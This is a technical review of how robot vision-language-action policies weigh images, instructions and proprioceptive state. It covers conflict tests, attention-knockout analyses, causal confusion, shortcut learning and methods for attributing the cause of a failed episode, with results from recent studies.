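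Whether a policy follows an instruction can also depend on whether the words identify the target by type or by position. On a real arm, the team trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and a single demonstration of each alternative. When they asked for the Sprite or the Fanta instead of the familiar Coke, the robot went for the correct can in 19 of 20 trials. When they asked for the left or right cup in a row of three identical cups, it went for the familiar middle cup in 15 of 20 trials.

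### Strengthening the instruction

Fang and colleagues also tried to correct the failures without retraining the policy. Their guidance method computes one action with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

If the gripper would move straight ahead without an instruction and 2 centimetres to the left with one, setting $\omega = 1.5$ moves it 3 centimetres to the left. If the instruction doesn't change the action, no value of $\omega$ can help.

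With $\omega = 1.5$, π0.5 touched the named object in 40.5% of runs, up from 30.8%. When a separate model trained without instructions supplied $a_{\text{uncond}}$, the rate rose to 46.3% and success rose to 21.7%. The instruction must therefore have already been pushing π0.5 in a useful direction, but too weakly. OpenVLA-OFT improved much less. Even with $\omega = 3$ and the separate model, it touched the named object in 11.3% of runs and completed 2.1% of the tasks. Its success rate on the familiar task fell from 78.6% to 41.0%, so the guidance mostly disrupted the old behaviour without producing the new one.

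In one comparison, they fine-tuned a version of π0.5 with the instruction masked at random and used it for both actions in the formula. On the suite with former background objects, this version touched the named object in 9.5% of runs, compared with 39.3% for the unmodified policy. The masked training had made the policy follow the scene more.

### Why the scene is often enough

A policy has little reason to learn from instructions if images already identify the task. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, tested how far images alone can go by training a VLA that never received an instruction. On 24 simulated tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it succeeded in 44.6% of runs, against 47.8% for a version trained with instructions. Their results on LIBERO depend on the suite:

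| Suite | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

This pattern is expected, because an instruction can add at most $H(L \mid V)$ to the information in the images, a limit Lian and colleagues also derive. They conclude that standard VLAs often ignore language, but retraining without instructions can't show whether a policy trained with instructions uses them. The experiment does show that a high score on RoboCasa or on three of the four LIBERO suites is no evidence that a policy follows instructions.

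In another of their tests, the model without instructions was trained on real-robot data and then tested in unfamiliar simulated scenes, where it almost never succeeded. A model of the same design trained with instructions averaged 55.2% on that benchmark. They present the first model's failure as key evidence that policies rely on visual shortcuts, but the comparison more directly suggests that instructions were useful there.

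Withholding the instruction from a trained policy gives less consistent results. Fei and colleagues report that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction on Object and degraded significantly only on Long. Fang and colleagues also found no loss on Object (98.2% success), but they measured 85.0% on Long and 10.0% on Goal. The Fang figures are more plausible because only the instruction identifies the task in Goal.

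### When the instruction overrides the camera

All these tests assume that a policy performing the familiar task is responding to the scene. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) shows that an instruction can also lead the robot to the wrong object. Suppose the yellow cup was always on the left in demonstrations of reaching for it, and the tester now asks for it when it is on the right. The policy may respond to the words "yellow cup" by reaching left, whatever is there, because the instruction triggers a familiar movement that the policy doesn't adjust to where the camera shows the cup.

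To detect this, the team chose five combinations of scene and instruction from LIBERO-Object in which three positions differed: the requested object's current position, its position in its own demonstrations, and the position of the scene's usual target. They recorded where the gripper first closed.

| Policy | Runs | Scene's usual target | Requested object's old place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
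| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The robots closed on the requested object in only 2 of 1,000 runs, so a test that recorded only success would not have distinguished the six policies. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went where the scene's usual task would take them, while the three π policies mostly went where the requested object used to be. The π policies' behavior also helps explain π0's earlier results, because if π0 needs the instruction to retrieve a movement, an empty instruction should ruin its performance and a new one should send it to the wrong place.

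### Two routes from instruction to action

In π0.5, an instruction can influence the action by two routes. On the image route, the image tokens attend to the instruction, and this can mark the part of the image that shows the named object. The action tokens then attend to the image tokens. On the direct route, the action tokens attend to the instruction tokens themselves.

Zhang and colleagues used attention knockouts to separate the routes. They closed the image route by stopping the image tokens from attending to the instruction, and the direct route by stopping the action tokens from attending to it. They tested π0.5 on five tasks, keeping the usual instruction but swapping the positions of its target and another object. The table gives counts out of 200 runs.

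| Route blocked | Closes on moved object | Closes at old place | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The count for the moved object excludes two of the five tasks, because in those the object stood where the policy might have reached out of habit. The count can therefore be at most 120 runs. The success figure covers all five tasks, so it can be higher.

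Blocking the image route in π0.5 eliminated every counted reach to the moved object, so the policy does use what the image shows about the target. Blocking the direct route more than doubled those reaches, and blocking both routes removed nearly all of them. The image route therefore guides the arm to the object's present position, while the direct route pulls it towards the old one. With the objects in their usual places, the policy still reached the target in 199 of 200 runs without the direct route. A knockout on familiar tasks, like those of Shi and colleagues, therefore makes the direct route look almost irrelevant, because its effect appears only when the two routes lead to different places.

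In another experiment, on the orange juice task, the team blocked the image route and let the action tokens read an instruction for a different object. The gripper closed at that object's old place in all 50 runs, compared with 30 of 50 when the action tokens read no instruction. In a similar test with the alphabet soup, the gripper went to the soup's old place in 29 of 50 runs with the soup's own instruction and in none without it. These tests cover only two tasks, but they support the idea that the direct route can retrieve a place from the words alone.

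The same knockouts lead to a different correction. π0.5 builds each action in small steps, and at every step it predicts a velocity $v$ that moves the draft action towards its final form. If $v_g$ is the part of $v$ that disappears when the image route closes, and $v_d$ the part that disappears when the direct route closes, the corrected velocity is

$$\tilde{v} = v + 5v_g - v_d$$

This raised success on moved targets in the Object suite from 16.6% to 40.8%. The weights came from trials on tasks that partly overlap with the test tasks. On runs that shared no task or starting state with those trials, success still rose from 13.9% to 28.2%.

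Fang's guidance left success in this test at 16.4%, and reaches for the moved alphabet soup fell from 21 to 5 out of 50. The guidance amplifies every effect of the instruction, including the tendency to reach towards the old location. "Too little influence from language" was therefore an incomplete diagnosis of π0.5, because the instruction had plenty of influence and some of it was harmful.

The diagnosis doesn't apply to π0, which almost never reached moved objects, whichever route was blocked. Zhang and colleagues also measured the attention from the words for an object to the part of the image showing it. After the object had moved, this attention was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5 but 0.8 times in π0, so π0 probably can't match the name to the object. Attention alone is weak evidence, but the knockout results are consistent with it here.

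### The same data, different models

A policy's habits depend partly on which pretrained network it builds on. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues trained several VLAs on the same two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, filming each task from its own camera angle. The angle was a visual shortcut, because it identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. They then crossed the pairs, giving one task's instruction with the other task's camera angle. A run counted as following the shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer the wrong bowl. These are averages over three training runs with the largest difference in angle:

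| Policy | Success, usual pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Follows camera angle, crossed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA on an older backbone | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |

The difference between 0% and 100% is far too large to be due to chance, though the 45% has a standard deviation of 26 points across training runs. A low shortcut rate doesn't by itself make a policy reliable. SmolVLA never followed the camera angle but still failed 90% of crossed runs, possibly because it chose the right bowl and missed.

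Gerigk and colleagues then looked for the shortcut inside the network. Let $h$ be the average representation of the action tokens in a crossed run, $c_{\text{task}}$ the average for usual runs with the same instruction, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ the average for usual runs with the same camera angle. Their action margin is

$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

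A positive margin means the representation is closer to the one that goes with the camera angle. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate. Calculating the margin requires no robot runs.

They blocked the action tokens' attention to one stream at a time, layer by layer, and measured how the margin changed. Images pulled the representation towards the shortcut in the early layers of all three models they plotted. In SmolVLA, language pulled it back in later layers. In models prone to the shortcut, this correction was weak or reversed. By those layers, though, the text positions may also hold visual information.

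A high internal measure of language influence did not guarantee the right behaviour. Penalising attention to images during training raised language's share of the combined effect of instruction and camera angle on the action representation to more than 90%, but π0.5 still followed the camera angle in 79% of crossed runs. A training method that kept changing how the images encoded the task worked better, cutting π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raising its success on crossed pairs from 0% to 48%. After that training, simple classifiers could still identify the task from the image representation, so the policy still encoded the cue but no longer followed it.

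### Do the findings conflict?

π0.5 follows the scene in Gerigk's experiment and mostly follows the instruction, to the wrong place, in Zhang's. The training data probably explain much of this difference. Gerigk's policies learned two tasks, each with its own camera angle, which gave them no reason to use the words. The π0.5 in Zhang's experiment had learned many LIBERO tasks, including the Goal tasks, which require the instruction.

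The models also differ. OpenVLA-OFT follows the scene in every conflict test reported here, and its performance on Object doesn't drop when the instruction is empty, so "vision overrides language" describes it well.

For π0.5, the result also depends on which places the test can distinguish. Jiang and colleagues found that after they changed the instruction on LIBERO-Object, the policy still went for the scene's original object in 86.5% of runs. Zhang and colleagues found that it closed its gripper at the original target's place in only 36 of 200 runs. In this suite, every task's target stands at one of two fixed positions. If the alphabet soup now stands where the tomato sauce used to be, a policy that retrieves that place from the words "tomato sauce" will pick up the soup. A test that records only the chosen object will then count the run as vision overriding language. Zhang's team avoided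 this by using only combinations in which the places differed. This explanation for the gap between the two results is likely but unconfirmed, because nobody has re-scored the other tests in this way. It could also apply to part of LIBERO-CF's count of familiar objects.

These two failures require different training data. A policy that acts on the scene and ignores the instruction needs training scenes in which different instructions require different actions. A policy that reaches for locations memorized in training needs demonstrations with the same object in many positions, and adding new instructions in fixed layouts might not fix this.

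### Tolerance and indifference look alike

Many tests of language robustness reword the instruction but keep the task the same. Fei and colleagues used a language model to add irrelevant chatter, replace object names with descriptions, or change how much reasoning the instruction required. Success fell by an average of 25.3 points across ten policies, and of the other kinds of change they tested, only new backgrounds caused a smaller drop.

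A policy can pass such a test by understanding the new wording or by paying no attention to any wording. Suppose each scene has one task and the robot's movements are flawless. Let $u$ be the share of runs in which the instruction determines what the robot does, and $p$ the chance that the policy interprets a rewording correctly. In the remaining runs, the robot does the scene's usual task, which happens to be right. Its success rate is

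$$1 - u(1 - p)$$

A score of 80% could come from a policy that always uses the instruction and understands 80% of rewordings ($u = 1$, $p = 0.8$), or from one that uses the instruction in 20% of runs and understands no rewordings ($u = 0.2$, $p = 0$). A conflict test with familiar wording would distinguish them, because the first policy would do the requested task every time and the second only 20% of the time.

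Real policies show the same ambiguity. With reworded instructions, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four LIBERO suites succeeded in 83.6% of runs and π0 in 61.0%, which suggests that OpenVLA-OFT handles language better. Results on LIBERO-CF suggest the opposite, because OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in 4.7% of runs and π0 in 28.8%.

Even two rewording tests can rank policies differently. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six robot policies on the language part of LIBERO-Plus and on LIBERO-Para, a separate benchmark of paraphrased instructions:

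| Policy | LIBERO-Plus, language | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Cosmos Policy | 89.1% | 70.5% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 89.0% | 75.7% |
| π0.5 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 83.9% | 74.3% |
| FastWAM | 67.0% | 51.2% |

The rank correlation between the two tests is only 0.60. Wang and colleagues report the tests separately for this reason, and they treat the figure as descriptive because it is based on six policies. Much of the disagreement comes from Cosmos Policy, which ranks second on one test and fifth on the other. Without it, the correlation would be 0.90. The Cosmos Policy results are among those the team still lists as awaiting verification. There is stronger evidence that LIBERO-Para is the harder test, since every policy scored 9 to 19 points lower on it.

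Neither column shows whether a policy follows instructions. Reporting the Goal suite separately would help, because a policy can't do well on it without using the instruction.

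## Telling vision from proprioception

Conflict tests between vision and language are easy to set up because a tester can change an instruction without moving anything in the scene. Vision and proprioception are harder to separate because both carry information about the robot's body. When the gripper moves 3 centimetres to the left, its position reading changes, and so does the image from every camera that sees the arm or is mounted on it.

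Proprioception can also show how far the robot is through a memorised movement. If every demonstrator lifted the white cup at about the same place and then carried it to the plate, the gripper's position and opening are enough to predict the next action. The images also show the stage of the task, but only they show whether the cup is in its usual place. A policy that relies on the gripper readings will therefore do well until someone moves the cup.

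Starting the robot in an unusual pose changes both the state reading and the images, so a fall in success could come from either stream or from both. This applies to the LIBERO-Plus tests that alter the robot's starting state.

### How an extra input can make a policy worse

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain how a policy can get worse when it receives more information. In their example, two networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. The first network's images show the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second network gets the same images with the dashboard hidden. The first network can predict the recorded braking almost perfectly by braking when the light is on. But when it drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. The second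 network has to learn to brake for the pedestrian because its images don't include the light.

The light is an effect of braking, and the first network treats it as a cause. The same thing can happen whenever an input contains traces of earlier actions, because experts often continue what they were just doing. To test this, de Haan's team added the previous action to the inputs in several simulated control tasks and Atari games. Policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match policies without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the policies with the extra input predicted the expert's actions on unseen recordings more accurately but scored lower when they played.

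Other researchers had already noticed that information about the past could harm driving policies. In one earlier result that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, a policy that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't. But when the two drove in a realistic video game, the policy with past positions averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other.

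Proprioception resembles the brake light because it records the result of the robot's earlier actions. Unlike the light, it often matters for choosing the right action. A robot that has to move its gripper to a cup needs to know where the gripper is, whether from vision or proprioception.

### Where in a task the damage occurs

*When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares policies that receive only images with policies that also receive proprioception, in this case the gripper's position, orientation and opening. It reports that the policies with proprioception perform 15.8% worse, but doesn't specify whether this is a difference in percentage points or a relative loss. Neither reading matches the main results. Across eight simulated tasks, average success was 72.6% without proprioception and 62.8% with it, a loss of 9.8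 points, or 13.5% in relative terms. Across six tasks on real robots, success fell from 63.3% to 43.3%, a loss of 20 points.

Including proprioceptive state alongside vision lowered success on all 14 tasks when the network concatenated the two streams' features. When the network summed the features instead, including state raised success on a simulated assembly task from 82% to 95%, though it still lowered success on most of the others.

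To find out when the damage occurs, Lu's team had the vision-only policy perform the assembly task, in which the robot fits a part onto a base. For ten time steps, they replaced its actions with the ones the policy with state chose from the same observations. This did little harm while the robot was moving steadily forward, but it noticeably lowered success when the robot was locating the base or fitting the part. Lu and colleagues call these periods motion transitions, when the robot changes its movement and has to find its next target.

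The swap shows when the policy with state makes the mistakes that lead to failure, but not whether vision causes them, because the two policies are separately trained networks and may differ in other ways. Locating and fitting also require precision, so any slightly worse policy might make most of these mistakes in those steps.

In a second, more direct test of the visual part, the team froze the image-processing part of the policy trained with state and trained a new output stage on its visual features alone. This succeeded in 61% of assembly runs, compared with 82.6% for the policy trained only on images. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the team trained every part of the vision-only policy, but it suggests that training with state produced poorer visual features.

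Lu and colleagues explain this through the gradients that train the network. For a simple policy, they write the predicted action as

$$\hat{a} = \big(\psi_s(f_s) + \psi_v(f_v)\big)\,W + b$$

where $f_s$ and $f_v$ are the features of the state and the images, $\psi_s$ and $\psi_v$ are the parts of the first output layer that process them, and $W$ and $b$ belong to the shared layers that follow. Training reduces the squared error $\|\hat{a} - a\|^2$, where $a$ is the recorded action, so each correction to the visual part is proportional to the remaining error. If the state already predicts the recorded action well, little error remains and the visual part learns slowly. When the gripper closes, for instance, only a few pixels change in the image, while the opening reading falls directly from 1 to 0.

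Their remedy, Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance (GAP), makes smaller corrections to the state-processing part during likely transitions:

$$\omega_s \leftarrow \omega_s - \lambda(1-\rho)\,\eta\,\nabla_{\omega_s}\mathcal{L}$$

Here $\omega_s$ are the parameters of that part, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training error, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\rho$ is the estimated probability of a transition and $\lambda$ is 0.3. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the correction is 3% of its normal size. The method raised average success on the simulated tasks to 80.7%, higher than the policies with and without state achieved. Success with the frozen visual features rose from 61% to 74%, and from 45% to 69% when the objects were outside their training positions.

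GAP changes neither the sensors nor the demonstrations, so the original policy's extra failures must have come from how it learned to use the state. The evidence that transitions are the critical periods is weaker, because the formula reduces corrections to 30% even when $\rho$ is zero. But the timing seems to matter, since success on assembly was 81% instead of 96% when a cruder method identified the transitions.

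### When a correct reading causes failure

In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether policies memorise positions from the proprioceptive state. They trained π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 centimetres high, then changed the table's height. The results table shows successes in 30 trials.

| Inputs | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
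|---|---|---|---|
| State, normal wrist camera | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| State shifted by hand to cancel the change in height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| State with random height errors added | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| No state, normal wrist camera | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| No state, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

At 72 centimetres, the state reading correctly showed that the gripper was lower than in the demonstrations. The robot failed every time with this reading and succeeded every time with a false one that matched the original table. The state stream therefore caused the failures, although nothing was wrong with the sensor.

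A faulty sensor could produce a similar result. If the table had stayed at 80 centimetres and the sensor had read 8 centimetres too low, shifting the reading by hand would probably have restored success as well. To tell the two cases apart, an engineer has to measure the gripper's height independently, for example with a ruler. If the reading is wrong, the sensor needs recalibrating, but if it is right, the policy has learned to depend on it too heavily and needs different training or no state input.

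The team tested five real-world tasks, including folding a shirt and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator. Removing the state raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% after horizontal shifts. The team tested new heights only on the three pick-and-place tasks. These gains depend on two conditions.

The policy has to output the gripper's movement relative to its current pose. Policies without state that output absolute gripper poses or joint angles succeeded every time in the original set-up but never after a shift, and those that output changes in joint angles failed in the same way. On a higher table, the wrist camera may see the same view and the gripper may need the same movement, but the arm is in a different posture, so the same changes in joint angles move the gripper differently.

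The cameras also have to show everything the task requires. With only an overhead camera, the policy without state succeeded in 21.7% of runs at new heights. Adding two wide-angle wrist cameras raised this to 98.3%. Removing the overhead camera then raised success from 58.3% to 100% after horizontal shifts, and from 0% to 100% on a table 100 centimetres high.

The study attributes the overhead camera's effect to images that no longer resemble the training data. An overhead camera also shows where the arm and the table are in the room, so it may let a policy memorise the same positions that the state provides. Removing the state stream therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy stops relying on the robot's absolute position.

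### A closed gripper with nothing in it

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, study what they call false completion, where a policy acts as if it has finished a task although the images show that it hasn't. To make proprioception and the images disagree, they closed a real robot's gripper near a cup without grasping the cup. The gripper reading resembled the one after a successful grasp, but the camera showed the cup still outside the gripper.

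With its state input intact, π0 carried on towards the box where the cup belonged in 46 of 50 trials and went back for the cup in four. When the team set the state to zero, the policy carried on in 17 trials and went back in 33. Changing the state input alone changed the robot's behaviour in most trials. As with the lower table, the state reading was correct. The gripper had closed, but the policy wrongly treated this as a successful grasp.

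Li and colleagues conclude that removing the state made the policy rely more on vision. That is plausible, but if the zero that replaced the state resembles an open gripper's reading, the policy might have gone back for the cup because of that false reading. Repeating the test with several replacement values would help rule this out. The 17 trials in which the robot still carried on suggest that state wasn't the only cause, perhaps because an empty closed gripper also looks much like one holding the cup in the images.

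The team also built a simulated benchmark of eight tasks in which an object falls, two objects swap places, or the target and its destination move. π0 succeeded in 36% of runs. Their own policy, ReViP, keeps the state but adds a second vision-language model that describes the stage of the task from the current image, for example that the gripper is no longer holding the cream cheese. ReViP succeeded in 59% of runs, or 62% with a larger second model. The gain shows that better visual information about progress helps, but not that π0 failed because of the state, since the added model could also compensate for poor visual processing.

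The tasks with falling objects are an imperfect test of conflict between vision and proprioception. The simulator makes the object fall by forcing the gripper open, so the state reading also shows, at least briefly, that the grasp has ended.

### Why removing state can cost almost nothing or almost everything

On the standard LIBERO tasks, masking the state lowered π0's average success from 94.2% to 90.5%. The loss was 2.0 points on Spatial, 3.0 on Object, 5.2 on Goal and 4.6 on Long. Other experiments found no loss at all, or a collapse:

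| Source | Policy and tasks | How the state was missing | With state | Without state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | π0, LIBERO | Trained without it | 93.8% | 94.5% |
| Suh and colleagues | π0.5, three LIBERO suites | Trained without it | 93.1% | 94.4% |
| Li and colleagues | π0, LIBERO | Masked, retraining not stated | 94.2% | 90.5% |
| Li and colleagues | π0, real cup task | Set to zero | 70% | 40% |
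| Chen and colleagues | Small policy, LIBERO | Apparently trained without it | 94.5% | 24.5% |

Training π0 without state did not lower its score on LIBERO, but masking the state lowered it by 3.7 points. If Li's team masked the state only at test time, the drop probably reflects the policy's dependence on an input it was trained with. If they retrained the policy, the drop reflects some other difference between the two experiments. Either way, the images supply nearly all the information π0 needs for these tasks.

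Chen's small policy lost 70 points on the same benchmark, so different tasks can't explain the difference. An unfamiliar replacement input can't explain it either if the policy was trained without state. The most likely explanation is the policy itself. π0 and π0.5 build on large pretrained vision-language models and may extract the arm's position from images more reliably. The policies also differ in architecture and training, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

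The result on the real cup task needs another explanation, because π0 lost 30 points there and only 3.7 in simulation. On the real arm, the policy received joint angles and produced joint commands. The right command depended on the arm's actual posture, and a row of zeros probably described a different one. Replacing the state with zeros may therefore have caused most of the drop, though the real task also used different cameras and far fewer demonstrations. Training the same policy without state and testing it on the cup task would show whether the zeros were mainly responsible.

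### When state helps

A second team, Zhao and colleagues (2026), found that the benefit of state depends on the task and on how the state enters the network. The small average gains that they measured with π0.5 on 45 kitchen tasks hide larger differences between kinds of task:

| Tasks | No state | State as text | State with image and language features | State in a separate module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
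| Moving objects | 61.7% | 68.7% | 63.2% | 61.6% |
| Doors, drawers and similar objects | 62.7% | 64.3% | 68.8% | 68.5% |
| Knobs and switches | 39.5% | 40.3% | 38.3% | 42.8% |

Writing the state as text helped most with moving objects, while passing it alongside the image and language features helped most with doors and drawers. The same input can therefore look useful or useless depending on where the designers feed it into the model. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not be real.

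On 20 longer tasks, each with two or three steps, state helped more when the policy received a series of readings instead of only the current one. Without state, the policy succeeded in 28.4% of runs. Feeding only the current reading to the part that generates actions gave 28.2%, while feeding in the last eight readings gave 39.0%. To check whether the gain came only from added network capacity, the team trained a version with eight copies of the current reading. It succeeded in 30.8% of runs, so most of the improvement came from the changes between readings.

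In these experiments, a short history of readings helped, but lengthening it to as many as 96 readings eventually lowered success, especially with knobs and switches. The short history helped even though it reveals the robot's earlier actions, which could lead to causal confusion. Recent readings can show which way the arm is moving or which step it has finished, which a single image may not show. Older readings may add little except a record of the path so far.

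The state in this study also includes the position of the robot's mobile base in the kitchen, so some of the benefit could come from knowing where the robot is standing, which joint sensors alone wouldn't reveal.

### Start poses change both streams

In *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, Jung and Park (2026) studied a case in which the robot's starting pose became a shortcut. They trained versions of GR00T N1.5 to make a simulated humanoid pick up an apple with either hand and put it on a plate. In their first dataset, the robot started in one pose when the apple was on its left and another when the apple was on its right, so a policy could choose a hand from the starting pose without locating the apple.

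They then collected a dataset of about the same size with eight starting poses, each paired with apples on both sides. Across six test poses, average success rose from 5.8% to 63.3% for a policy without wrist cameras and from 14.2% to 72.5% for one with them. In the new data, pose no longer predicted apple position, but the poses were also more varied, so the improvement could come from either change or both.

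To separate a habit of using one hand from a response to the apple, Jung and Park compared how much each side of the body moved early in a run. If $A_R$ and $A_L$ are the amounts of movement on the right and left, the score is

$$H = \frac{A_R - A_L}{A_R + A_L}$$

Let $\mu_r$ and $\mu_\ell$ be the average scores with the apple on the right and on the left. The habit is $(\mu_r + \mu_\ell)/2$, and the response to the apple is $(\mu_r - \mu_\ell)/2$. For example, if the averages are 0.7 and 0.5, the habit is 0.6 and the response is only 0.1, so the robot favours its right hand wherever the apple is.

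One starting pose still caused trouble after the change of dataset. With the apple on the left, the policy with wrist cameras reached with the right hand in 7 of 8 runs. Jung and Park then set two right-arm joints to their angles from a similar pose that didn't cause the problem, and the robot reached with the right hand in 0 of 4 runs. The reverse swap raised right-hand reaches from 0 of 12 to 7 of 7. Swapping two other joints had no such effect, but this is a weak control because those joints differed less between the poses.

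These small experiments are good evidence that the arm's posture affected the choice of hand. They can't show whether the policy got the posture from the state or from the images, because moving the joints changed both. The camera images clearly affected the choice too. Masking the right wrist camera reduced right-hand reaches for apples on the left from 97.1% to 40.5%, while masking the left one reduced them only to 88.2%. Wrist cameras raised average success over 17 starting poses from 61.5% to 76.8%, but at the troublesome pose they strengthened the right-hand bias and success fell from 85% to 60%.

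A tester could separate the streams by combining the images from one starting pose with the state from another. Write $h(v, s)$ for the share of runs in which the robot reaches with its right hand, given images from pose $v$ and state from pose $s$. For poses $A$ and $B$, the effects of changing only the state and only the images are

$$h(A,B) - h(A,A) \qquad \text{and} \qquad h(B,A) - h(A,A)$$

If both effects are small but $h(B,B) - h(A,A)$ is large, the habit appears only when both streams show the new pose. The pen experiment used one such mixed combination, pairing images from the 72-centimetre table with a state reading shifted to match the 80-centimetre table. As in that experiment, the tester has to keep shifting the reading as the arm moves, because a reading frozen at its starting value would soon contradict the images in ways beyond the intended height difference.

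## Attributing a single failed episode

Mixing images from one pose with a state reading from another shows how a policy behaves over many runs, but not what went wrong in a particular failed run. A bad reading from a stream the policy barely uses may have caused the failure, even if the streams it relies on heavily worked correctly.

Knowing a policy's general weaknesses isn't enough to explain why a particular episode failed. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network to predict which changes to a scene, such as a new object colour or dimmer light, are most likely to make a robot fail. Ranking changes this way helps engineers choose what to test. But if red cubes and dim light both rank high, and the failed episode had both, the ranking doesn't show which one contributed to the failure.

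### Attribution by repair

One way to explain a failure is to ask how much less likely it would have been if one fault had been repaired and everything else had stayed the same. This is the quantity $\Delta_k$ that Sobolewski and colleagues define for visual disturbances. It extends easily to a set $K$ of faults that an engineer repairs together:

$$\Delta_K(c; s) = r(c; s) - r(c^{\setminus K}; s)$$

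As before, $r$ is the probability of failure, $c$ the set of faults present and $s$ the scene.

Because $\Delta$ is a difference between probabilities, it doesn't fully determine what would have happened in one particular run. Suppose the robot fails in 90% of runs in dim light and 10% in bright light. Of 100 dim runs, 90 fail, and only 10 would have failed in bright light, so at least 80 of the 90 failures would have been successes in bright light. An engineer can be fairly sure that brighter light would have prevented any one of them. If the rates are 60% and 50%, anywhere from 10 to 50 of the 60 failures would have been successes in bright light, so the engineer can't tell whether dim light caused a particular failure, even though bright light helps on average.

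### Estimating the benefit from one image

Measuring $\Delta$ directly requires many reruns, so Sobolewski's team instead trained a separate risk model that estimates $\Delta$ from the current image and the instruction. The pretrained network SigLIP turns the image into 1,152 numbers, and nine more numbers represent the task. One encoder turns all these numbers into a description of the scene, $z_s$, and another turns them into a description of the disturbances, $z_c$, with a block of four numbers for each known type of disturbance. The model then predicts the risk of failure, $\hat{r}$, from both descriptions.

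To estimate the effect of a repair, the model sets one block to zero and predicts the risk again:

$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \max\big(0,\; \hat{r}(z_c; z_s) - \hat{r}(z_c^{\setminus k}; z_s)\big)$$

Zero isn't automatically a neutral value, as with any replacement. The team therefore trained the model to treat a zero block as the absence of that disturbance. Besides learning to predict whether each episode failed, the model had several other training goals:

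| Training goal | Effect of leaving it out, for OpenVLA |
|---|---|
| Each block shows whether its disturbance is present | Detection accuracy fell from 99.4% to 49.3%, and attribution error rose from 0.092 to 0.370 |
| A block is close to zero when its disturbance is absent | Average error barely changed, but the loss from choosing the wrong repair rose from 0.010 to 0.040 |
| Zeroing a block gives the same average risk as images without that disturbance | Attribution error rose from 0.092 to 0.132 |
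| The scene description contains no information about disturbances | Attribution error changed little, but the scene description revealed disturbances almost perfectly |

Even with all these goals, the scene description contained some information about the disturbances, so the separation is only approximate. But this seems to have done little harm to the estimates.

The simulated data came from the LIBERO-Object suite. The disturbances were changes to the lighting, table surface or camera viewpoint, an extra object, blur, and fog. For each policy, the team ran 200 undisturbed episodes and 100 for each of 23 disturbances or combinations, 2,500 in total. They compared the model with a network that didn't separate scene from disturbance, and with three general vision-language models: GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The table gives the average error in $\Delta$, where 0.1 means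 ten percentage points of risk.

| Method | OpenVLA, one disturbance | OpenVLA, several | π0.5, one | π0.5, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scene and disturbance | 0.095 | 0.101 | 0.019 | 0.064 |
| No separation | 0.416 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.169 |
| Vision-language models | 0.207–0.246 | 0.237–0.308 | 0.332–0.405 | 0.252–0.310 |

The vision-language models saw examples of successful and failed runs and gave each disturbance a responsibility score from 0 to 10, which the team rescaled to between 0 and 1. Some of their error may therefore come from treating these scores as probabilities. They did better at choosing which disturbance to repair first, though still worse than the specialised model. For π0.5 with several disturbances, repairing the one that GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 scored highest reduced risk by an average of 2.6 points less than the best choice would have, compared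 with 0.5 points less for the specialised model. For OpenVLA, the shortfalls were about 10 points and 1 point.

The true values in this comparison are uncertain because the team calculated them from the fifth of the episodes held back for testing, about 20 per combination. With so few runs, a difference between two failure rates can easily be off by 10 points or more. The team compared all the methods against the same noisy values, so the ranking of methods is more reliable than the exact errors.

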